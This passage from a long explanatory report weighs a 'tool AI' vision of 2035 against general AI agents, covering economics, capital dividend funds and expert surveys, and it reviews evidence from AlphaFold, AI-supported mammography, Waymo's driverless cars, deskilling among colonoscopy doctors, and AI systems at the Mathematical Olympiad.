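where both kinds of growth are factors, such as 2 for a doubling. Every accountant in the example keeps the final say over the accounts. What happens to jobs depends on how much more of the service people want when it becomes cheap. A household needs one tax return a year at any price, but a company with a long list of unbuilt software might buy far more programming.

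"Pro-worker" AI usually means AI that makes human skill more valuable or creates new work for people, rather than doing existing work without them. A tool that helps a nurse make diagnoses that once required a doctor is pro-worker for the nurse, but it may lower what the doctor can charge. Human approval alone therefore does not make a tool pro-worker, and an employer can use the same tool to expand a service or to cut its staff.

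In a comment on the launch post, David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies food and energy supplies in disasters, was more optimistic about poverty than Petrini and Erkers, who expect it to remain a problem in their 2035. He thought that if AI automated knowledge work, growing demand for physical work would lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots filled nearly all those jobs too. Richer customers might want more houses and care, but displaced office workers would also look for physical jobs, which would push wages down, and many would need years of training before they could wire a house. His argument holds only if demand for physical work grows faster than the number of people who can do it, and the scenario's robotics fleets would make that less likely.

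Forecasters expect no sudden collapse in office employment. In June 2026, 11 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, gave a 6 percent chance that employment in two groups of American industries would fall by more than 1 percent in any single month before 2030. The groups are finance and insurance, and professional and technical services. This forecast still leaves room for a large gradual decline. If employment fell by 0.5 percent every month for four years, it would never cross the threshold, but about 21 percent of the jobs would disappear.

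### Capital dividend funds

Petrini and Erkers want people to have income that does not depend on wages. Their national and regional "capital dividend funds" would own shares in automated businesses and pay the dividends to citizens. Denkenberger considered this very important because people who lose their wages could still have income and influence through ownership.

The funds would have to be large. To pay £1,000 a year to each adult in a country with 10 million adults, a fund would need £10 billion in annual dividends. If companies pay out 4 percent of their market value each year, the fund must own shares worth £250 billion. Paying each adult £10,000, which might be enough for a very modest life, would require £2.5 trillion. The government could buy the shares with taxes or borrowing, or require companies to issue new shares to the fund. Buying early is cheaper if AI companies later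 become much more valuable, but taxpayers would take the loss if they did not.

Petrini and Erkers call the payments "universal basic capital", although the fund would hold the shares and citizens would receive only the income. Epoch AI compares such arrangements by how much control they give citizens. With a basic income paid from taxes, citizens influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, gives citizens somewhat more control, because the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever the company does business. The capital dividend fund seems to be the second kind. A citizen could not sell a share of it to start a business, and a government could use the fund's votes for purposes that citizens dislike.

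National funds would also do little for people in countries that own few AI companies. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* warns that countries with leading AI laboratories and digital infrastructure may capture a disproportionate share of the wealth. Countries that rely on cheap labour or on money sent home by workers abroad would struggle to adapt. Narrow tools could cause this problem without general agents. If a tool lets one clerk in London do the work of five in Manila, the clerks in Manila would lose their wages while a British fund received the dividends. A fund could avoid this by paying people in other countries, but voters would have to agree.

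### What an economy of tools might give up

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, compares economic growth in a world where AI only helps people to work with growth in a world where autonomous AI agents perform tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. The full RAND report calls these "Tool World" and "Agent World". Sytsma treats them as stylised extremes, so a real economy could fall between them.

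A textbook formula shows why copying matters. Economists often describe output *Y* as depending on capital *K*, such as machines and buildings, and labour *L*:

*Y* = *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7.

If companies double their machines but not their workers, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23 percent, because there are too few people to use the new equipment. Each further doubling costs twice as much as the last but adds only another 23 percent. If agents can do everything workers do, companies can also double labor, *L*, by making more agents, and output doubles. After four doublings of both, output is 16 times its original level, compared with 2.3 times for machines alone.

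Better tools would raise the lower figure by letting each person produce more. But as long as each job needs a person, the number of people limits growth. The promise that tools can provide most of AGI's benefits is therefore more plausible for particular inventions, such as a new drug, than for total output.

Ordinary workers might still prefer the slower economy. In this formula, wages make up 70 percent of income however many machines there are, provided employers pay workers according to what they add to output. Once agents can do the same jobs, an employer has no reason to pay a person much more than an agent costs to run. Total income would be much higher, but most of it would go to the owners of agents and equipment unless governments redistributed it. Capital dividend funds would therefore be more necessary in a world of agents than in the world for which Petrini and Erkers propose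 them.

Aguirre argues that tool AI would still be an enormous industry and that smaller models would need plenty of hardware even under his caps.

### Daily life and human judgment

Petrini and Erkers's scenario depends on people continuing to exercise judgment, and many experts doubt that they will. For *Being Human in 2035*, Anderson and Rainie (2025) asked 301 experts how AI would change people over the following decade. The experts expected mostly negative effects on nine traits, including empathy, complex thinking, the ability to act independently and a sense of purpose. They expected mostly positive effects on three: curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

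Anderson and Rainie asked about AI in general, but even an AI that cannot act on its own can cause several of the losses the experts feared. A student who asks a chatbot for every essay plan gets less practice at planning, even if they approve each plan. A manager who always accepts a tool's ranking of job applicants may forget how to judge them without it. Rules requiring human approval would not prevent this. Schools and employers would have to set aside some work for people to do unaided, and accept that it would take longer.

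A later survey by the same centre at Elon University (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) raises a related doubt. Of the experts surveyed, 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger part in daily life and key social systems within ten years, while 13 percent thought such a change was 20 to 30 years away. Once AI was that advanced, 56 percent expected it to influence, guide or control a large part of what people decide and do. But influence is very different from control. A doctor who reads an AI's second opinion before every diagnosis is influenced by AI all day and may still be in charge.

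### The companion scenario

A single company or government could run every tool in the first scenario, because limiting what AI can do does not determine who owns it. Petrini and Erkers focus on this danger in the d/acc scenario, in which communities run more of their own infrastructure and use technology to protect themselves. D/acc stands for decentralised, democratic, defensive and differential acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies, such as vaccines, ahead of more dangerous ones.

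One of the scenario's examples is a town with solar panels and batteries that stay connected to the national grid. On a normal day, software charges the batteries when power is cheap and sells the stored power when it is expensive. If the grid fails, the town disconnects within moments and supplies itself. Income from the trading pays for the emergency protection, so the town does not need to buy a backup system that stands idle.

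Denkenberger agreed that selling services to the grid made more sense than leaving it, but objected that batteries were far too expensive for storing several days of power. Battery capacity that stores power every afternoon and sells it every evening earns money about 365 times a year. Extra capacity for the third day of a blackout may be needed only once in several years, so it earns almost nothing. Denkenberger suggested compressed air or pumped water as cheaper large-scale storage, and also criticised the scenario's local container farms because growing crops under artificial light uses a lot of energy.

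Petrini and Erkers concede that richer communities could afford several days of backup while poorer ones would remain exposed. Their d/acc world would therefore have its own inequality, even though it spreads control more widely.

The two scenarios can support each other, since narrow tools for detecting computer intrusions or designing vaccines would suit both. They conflict over access to powerful models, because decentralisation favours letting anyone download and modify a model, while a world of tools may need the kind of limits on release that Aguirre proposes. The Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) discusses both combining the pathways and the trade-offs of decentralisation. A workable combination might restrict the most capable general models and distribute narrow defensive ones freely, but somebody would again have to decide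 which models are narrow.

### How many experts wanted this future

Petrini and Erkers report that "nearly every expert interviewed for this project preferred" a tool AI future, at least for the near term. The scenario credits 13 people for interviews and feedback. They include the economist Anton Korinek, Aguirre, Saffron Huang of Anthropic, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording. Three of the 13 worked at Anthropic, Google or DeepMind, so not everyone on the list came from groups that oppose the race to AGI. None is listed with a trade union, hospital or school, although nurses and teachers would use many of the tools.

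Neither the launch post nor the project's front page explains how Petrini and Erkers chose these people. At least one had already publicly supported tool AI. In March 2025, five months before the scenarios appeared, Aguirre promoted it as an alternative to AGI in the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025). Inviting supporters is a sensible way to work out an idea in detail, but a poor way to find out how popular it is.

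The sample was also small. If 12 of 13 randomly chosen experts preferred tool AI, the usual statistical method would estimate support among all experts at between about 64 and nearly 100 percent. These experts were not chosen randomly, so even that wide range is unjustified. Anderson and Rainie's sample was not random either, but they said so and explained how they had invited people.

Denkenberger pointed to contrary evidence from two online surveys. Banning AI agents had little support among LessWrong readers and received one of 39 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing good as effectively as possible. If 20 percent of that forum's readers had favoured a ban and the voters were a random sample of them, the chance of so few votes for a ban would have been about 0.2 percent. However, the voters chose to take part, so this survey cannot establish what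 most experts think either.

The two results are also compatible, since someone can prefer a future without autonomous AI and still oppose a ban, perhaps because it would be hard to enforce. Denkenberger noted that the surveys implied a permanent ban, while the interviews concerned the near term. Erkers replied that people had seen tool AI as "a great solution, but mostly interim", and might have reacted very differently to a future that was "locked in forever". In Erkers's interpretation, they valued tool AI for its option value, meaning that it kept the choice about AGI open until more was known. Society could first adapt to tools and build better institutions, then develop AGI later.

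This makes the scenario easier to support, but it also changes what would count as success. Waiting preserves a choice only if nobody else builds AGI in the meantime. Suppose that AGI built today would have an 80 percent chance of going well, and that ten years of preparation would raise this to 95 percent. If a reckless group builds it during those ten years, the chance falls to 60 percent. With probability *q* that this happens, the overall chance after choosing to wait is

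95 × (1 − *q*) + 60 × *q* = 95 − 35*q* percent.

Waiting is better than building today only if *q* is below about 43 percent. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the benefits people would miss during the delay. But it shows why supporters of an interim stage need some way to restrain the companies and countries that do not want one.

### The scenario's conditions in late 2026

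A world of tools in 2035 requires developers to put most of their effort into systems with limited agency, and to keep doing so as general agents become more profitable. By late 2026, the leading companies were instead concentrating on general agents. People can still change course, but the longer they wait, the more they would have to give up.

A second condition is that AGI does not arrive first, or that people decline to use it as an agent. In July 2026, the median forecast among about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus was that the first "weakly general" AI, as the site defines it, would arrive in September 2027. A month earlier, the median had been June 2028. The July median for the first general AI, which must pass harder tests, was November 2030. Both dates are well before 2035, and developers have so far turned their most capable models into agents.

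Willingness to set limits has progressed further, as OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply show. Such limits would slow the development of general agents but would not replace them with tools. They could therefore allow more time for the interim stage Erkers described, but would not bring it about.

The Foresight Institute also worked with Metaculus on forecasting questions about milestones in the institute's two scenarios. The questions remain open until 2030. To encourage discussion, the institute offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on them. The prize rewarded good reasoning, so judges could award it in November 2025, years before anyone would know which forecasts were right. Forecasters answering these dated questions have to say how likely each step is, whereas someone who only reads the scenario can always say that its world might still arrive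 by 2035.

### A hopeful future without AGI

Thilo Stadelmann, a computer scientist at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, describes a similar future that doesn't require anyone to give up AGI. In *AI in 2035*, he objects that most popular stories about AI are about extinction or mass unemployment, and argues that people need vivid accounts of better futures because they have to imagine a future before they can create it. In his 2035, people run AI locally and use it to strengthen their own work. He bases this on three premises, each of which removes a problem that Petrini and Erkers have to solve.

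| Premise | What it settles in advance | What people would otherwise need |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes no leap towards AGI | Nobody can build a dangerous general agent | Laws, treaties or technical limits |
| Developers adopt "pro-human" design | AI supports workers instead of replacing them | Changes to taxes, ownership or employment law |
| AI keeps learning after release, with far less computing power | People can run good AI on their own machines | Limits on the power of companies with large data centres |

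The scenario depends most on its first premise, that progress will level off between 2025 and 2028, as Stadelmann expects. A reader who accepts this has little reason to worry about races or bans. METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete show that progress has not levelled off so far. A plateau could still begin before 2028, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European research organisation, has also written a scenario in which technical limits keep AI narrow.

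The second premise doesn't explain why companies would choose pro-human design. An employer who can save money by replacing staff will often want AI that does so, and a developer who refuses to build it may lose the sale to a rival. Petrini and Erkers at least propose a source of income for people who lose out.

The third premise could undermine the first. Google DeepMind's scheme requires a general system to be able to learn new skills, so an AI that kept learning from its work would be closer to AGI than a fixed model of equal skill. It would also be harder to test than the fixed versions Drexler wanted, because copies learning in different homes and offices would soon differ from one another. If it needed little computing power, it would also fall below Aguirre's caps. Stadelmann can set these problems aside only by assuming that such continual learning would improve AI at particular jobs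 without making it much more general.

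## Three narrow systems in use: protein structures, mammograms and driverless cars

Hopeful scenarios of 2035 assume that bounded systems can do valuable work while people stay in charge. Three narrow systems already in use give some evidence on this. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, Transpara looks for breast cancer in mammograms, and Waymo's software drives taxis. A biologist can ignore AlphaFold's prediction, and in the main trial of Transpara at least one radiologist read every image, but a Waymo passenger has no part in the driving.

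### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Researchers who know the shape can often work out where a drug might attach, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that experiments had revealed the structures of around 100,000 proteins, while biologists knew the amino acid sequences of billions. AlphaFold, the program they built at the company DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence.

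AlphaFold's main clue comes from evolution. As *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains, amino acids that touch each other in the folded protein tend to mutate together. Suppose that positions 12 and 80 of a chain lie side by side once it has folded. If a mutation puts a larger amino acid at position 12, the protein may no longer fold properly unless a smaller one appears at position 80. Biologists who line up versions of the protein from several species might then see this pattern:

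| Species | Position 12 | Position 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Small | Large |
| Mouse | Small | Large |
| Frog | Large | Small |
| Yeast | Large | Small |

The two positions change together, so they are probably close in space even though they are 68 places apart on the chain. Four species would be weak evidence, but databases often contain thousands of related sequences.

AlphaFold first collects and aligns these sequences. Its neural network then works with two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of positions, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. The network's design also reflects the geometric rule that if A is near B and B is near C, A cannot be far from C. In the second stage, the network treats each amino acid as a separate piece, starts them all at the same point, then moves and rotates them to form a three-dimensional structure. AlphaFold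 feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it, and estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists had determined by experiment. They then used the trained network to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept those with high confidence scores, and trained a new network on both sets. AlphaFold therefore depends on decades of laboratory work, and few other fields have such a large collection of carefully checked answers.

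The CASP competition has tested methods for predicting protein structures since 1994. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes how entrants receive sequences and predict the structures while other groups determine them by experiment. The experimental results are not yet public, so entrants cannot look them up. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains that entered the archive after its training data ended, and the median error was 1.46 ångströms. AlphaFold was therefore also accurate outside the competition, though its errors were somewhat larger on complete chains.

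Decades of experiments had determined the structure of only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins. The free public database of AlphaFold predictions has since grown to more than 200 million structures. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* notes that researchers can download complete sets for 48 organisms. Hassabis and Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

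People still choose which protein to study, judge whether the confidence scores are high enough, and run experiments to find out what the protein does. The 2021 program also can't do much outside its task, such as predicting the position of a zinc atom, even when it could correctly arrange the amino acids that hold the atom in place. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, added DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, but it still works only on molecules.

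### What AlphaFold has changed in drug discovery

A researcher who once waited a year for a protein structure can now often start with a prediction. But MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that chemists developing drugs also need to know how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. They must then find out whether the molecule is safe and whether blocking the target helps patients.

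By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step takes. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and researchers spend one of those years finding the structure of the protein it targets. If AlphaFold made this step instant, development would still take nine years. Larger gains would have to come from choosing better drug candidates, so that fewer fail in trials on patients.

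Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, is trying to achieve this. In February 2026 it reported that its newer software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins and drug molecules fit together (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The software also estimates how tightly they bind. The company raised $5 billion in November, but its first drug candidates had not yet entered clinical trials. Other companies already have AI-discovered drugs in trials, and Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, treats these trials as an early indication of whether the technology helps. So far AlphaFold has changed how researchers begin a project much more than which medicines patients can get.

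Isomorphic Labs also says that it combines its prediction models with "powerful proprietary agents". AlphaFold is a tool in every sense, since it is narrow and takes no action, but an agent could use it.

### Reading mammograms with AI

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each one, but they still miss some cancers, and many countries have too few radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish test of whether AI could reduce the work without missing more cancers. Transpara, a commercial program, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score.

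| Score | Expected share of examinations | Who read them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | About 70% | One radiologist |
| 8 or 9 | About 20% | One radiologist, with suspicious areas marked by the program |
| 10 | About 10% | Two radiologists, with suspicious areas marked by the program |

Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the image before turning on the marks. If an examination was in the riskiest 1 percent, they were to call the woman back for more tests unless the program had made an obvious mistake. They could also take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

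Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including "interval cancers", those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the numbers of cases.

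| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms, as a share of women screened | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The detection rates in the fourth row are the cancers found at screening divided by all known cancers. With AI, the rate is 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5 percent. The difference between the groups was statistically significant.

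Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces them. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and it did.

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the women they screened had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for some of the gap. Some of the other 65 cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The results from Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no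 increase in the lowest-grade cancers. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

The effect on workload is clearer. If 90 percent of examinations need one reading and 10 percent need two, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per examination, instead of 2. This is a reduction of 45 percent, close to the 44.2 percent found in the trial. Nearly all of the reduction comes from removing the second reader for women with lower scores. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, since the procedure still needs at least one for every examination. Radiologists also served as a backup for the 342 examinations that the software failed to analyse.

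The trial used one AI program and one type of X-ray machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The program is also no use for other kinds of scan. Better software may not find the remaining cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the trial's version of Transpara with a newer one and found that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, up from 87.1 percent. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45 percent.

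### Waymo and action without approval

A Waymo car has cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Its software combines their readings with a detailed map, identifies nearby vehicles and people, predicts where they will go and chooses a path. It then steers and brakes without human approval. Approving each action would be impossible at highway speeds, because a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 58 metres in the two seconds that a remote supervisor might need to approve a lane change.

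Waymo has done its own comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The result depends partly on which human drivers Waymo treats as comparable. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, added that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so old miles may be weak evidence about the current cars.

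The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million miles of driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the institute's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin, Texas, as an exception. Hughes objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026) that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

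Together, the two comparisons make it likely that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do on the streets where the cars usually drive. They cannot yet show much about deaths, because the expected number is too small for a reliable comparison. American road crashes kill a little more than one person per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused roughly three deaths over Waymo's 270 million miles.

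A good average can also hide failures in unusual situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company said there had been no injuries or collisions. By the end of the month, it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

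Similar incidents had led to a pause in May. Waymo made changes and began restoring the service in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Drexler considered central training an advantage because a developer could learn from every car and send them all the same improvement. Central training also gives every car the same weakness, as when three of them entered one closure on the same day.

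These failures happened within the system's own field. A person who has never seen patrol cars hold back traffic can usually guess what the officers want, because people know what police do. A narrow driving system may need examples of the situation or engineers who anticipate it. This suggests a narrow system can perform very well on average and still lack the general knowledge that unusual cases require.

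Remote staff can still help a car that encounters a problem, which is why Reimer prefers to call the cars "highly automated". But this help is of little use if the car carries on and nobody notices the problem. In November the effective check was a regulator that could suspend the freeway service. California still allowed Waymo to drive on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. So a future limited to narrow AI would still need public authorities to supervise machines that act on their own.

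### Whether doctors lose skill when they work with AI

Gwern argued that people who mostly approve a machine's choices eventually stop improving on them. Researchers can test this more directly in medicine by measuring how well doctors perform when the AI is off.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The system was then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

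The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they examined without it afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and remained so after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less attentive when it is off.

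The fall in detection rates may have other explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have changed the mix of patients and how rushed the doctors were. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The fall was also largest at clinics that had started with unusually high detection rates, so some of it could be a return to normal.

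Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the examinations with AI, which is also below the original 28.4 percent, though this difference was not statistically significant. Earlier trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the AI was helping as usual, something else must have lowered detection, possibly a loss of skill or a change in the patients. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same, so there is no clear sign that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

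Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom each doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres wide.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
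|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because they measured performance after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days.

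This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with a fall to as low as about 23 percent or a rise to as high as about 31 percent, so a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland could have gone undetected. The less experienced doctors gained about two years of ordinary practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also performed very few examinations in the last period.

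Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result "a reassuring signal", although three years is again long enough for ordinary experience to improve a doctor's skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but studied only six. These studies make a large and lasting loss of skill look unlikely in colonoscopy, but a smaller or temporary loss remains possible.

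### What happens when the AI is wrong

A reviewer can trust the AI too much even without losing any skill. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
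|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in practice, because real systems make far fewer mistakes and the readings had no consequences for patients.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez reports a British study in which ten readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39 percent, compared with 71 percent when they worked alone. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers. Readers who judged the images independently would catch about 7 of those 10 and miss 3. Readers who relaxed because the AI had marked nothing would catch about 4 and miss 6, twice as many. The British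 study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the true effect may be weaker.

The Swedish procedure partly guards against this, because radiologists read each image before they see the marks. But they do see the risk score, and a low score could make them less careful. The trial measured how many cancers radiologists and AI found together, so its results include any such effect. This makes the trial much better evidence about screening than a test of the AI alone.

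Human review can also waste good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors who could consult GPT-4 and 74 percent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that the kind of task matters, because a radiologist can quickly inspect a spot that the AI has marked, but checking a whole diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. No study has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, human review will work best for narrow tools that point to something a person can easily check.

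Some systems fail often without any single reviewer noticing. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later checked its warnings against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alarms were false. The program was narrow and doctors made all the decisions, but each doctor saw only a few patients at a time, so none could easily have worked out these rates.

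Doctors don't always have to review the output. In a trial with 900 people, an AI that detects diabetic eye disease identified 87.2 percent of those who had it and cleared 90.7 percent of those who did not, with no specialist checking its answers. These results met the targets agreed with the American drug regulator. The safety of such a system depends on testing it before use and monitoring it afterwards.

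Where doctors do remain responsible, Sánchez proposes that hospitals record how often the doctors overrule the AI and regularly test how well they work without it. A doctor who never overrules the AI may have an excellent one or may have stopped checking its results, and a test without the AI would help show which. Nobody has yet shown that these measures improve patients' safety.

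## Whether specialised systems keep up with general ones: mathematics and software

AlphaFold and Transpara are useful in their fields, but the tool AI vision depends on the larger claim that narrow systems can deliver most of what people want from AI. If general systems become much better at the work people value, a society that does without them gives up more each year. Mathematics allows the clearest comparison because specialised and general systems have attempted the same kinds of problem and a proof is either valid or invalid.

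### Two specialised systems at the 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, attempted that year's problems.

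AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician can write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, add them, and rewrite the total as 2(*a* + *b*), which is even by definition. Lean checks that each line follows from the definitions and the earlier lines. If the mathematician mistakenly rewrote the total as 2*ab*, Lean would reject the proof. Lean can fill in some routine steps, but a person or another program has to supply the ideas.

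Lean gave Google DeepMind a reliable way to train AlphaProof. A version of Gemini, Google's general model, first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for steps that would prove or disprove each statement. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, AlphaProof's language model learned from it and became better at harder problems. Lean rejected false proofs, however plausible, so they received no reward. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of the problems and continued to train on them.

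AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules to work out what follows from the facts in a diagram. The language model could suggest adding a new point or line. In the 2024 geometry problem, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point that formed a right angle with two corners of a triangle. This created pairs of similar triangles, which were enough to complete the proof, and the solution took 19 seconds.

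The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem in the contest, which only five students solved. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Experts had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

Google DeepMind used a general model, Gemini, to build these specialised systems. Gemini prepared a million formal problems for training AlphaProof, and AlphaGeometry 2's language model was based on Gemini.

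### General models reach a perfect score

In 2025 a general model did better. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Gemini solved five problems and scored 35 points. It read the official problems, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its own model, and they also gave it 35 points. GDN Online reports that Google and OpenAI both used general-purpose reasoning models.

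Luong and Lockhart explain, however, that Google trained this version of Gemini on additional theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions and added tips on Olympiad problems to its instructions. The comparison is therefore between systems built only for mathematics and a general model with extra preparation in it. The problems also differed between the two years, so the seven-point rise is not an exact measure of progress. The improvement in convenience is clearer, since experts no longer had to translate anything and the computing time fell from days to hours.

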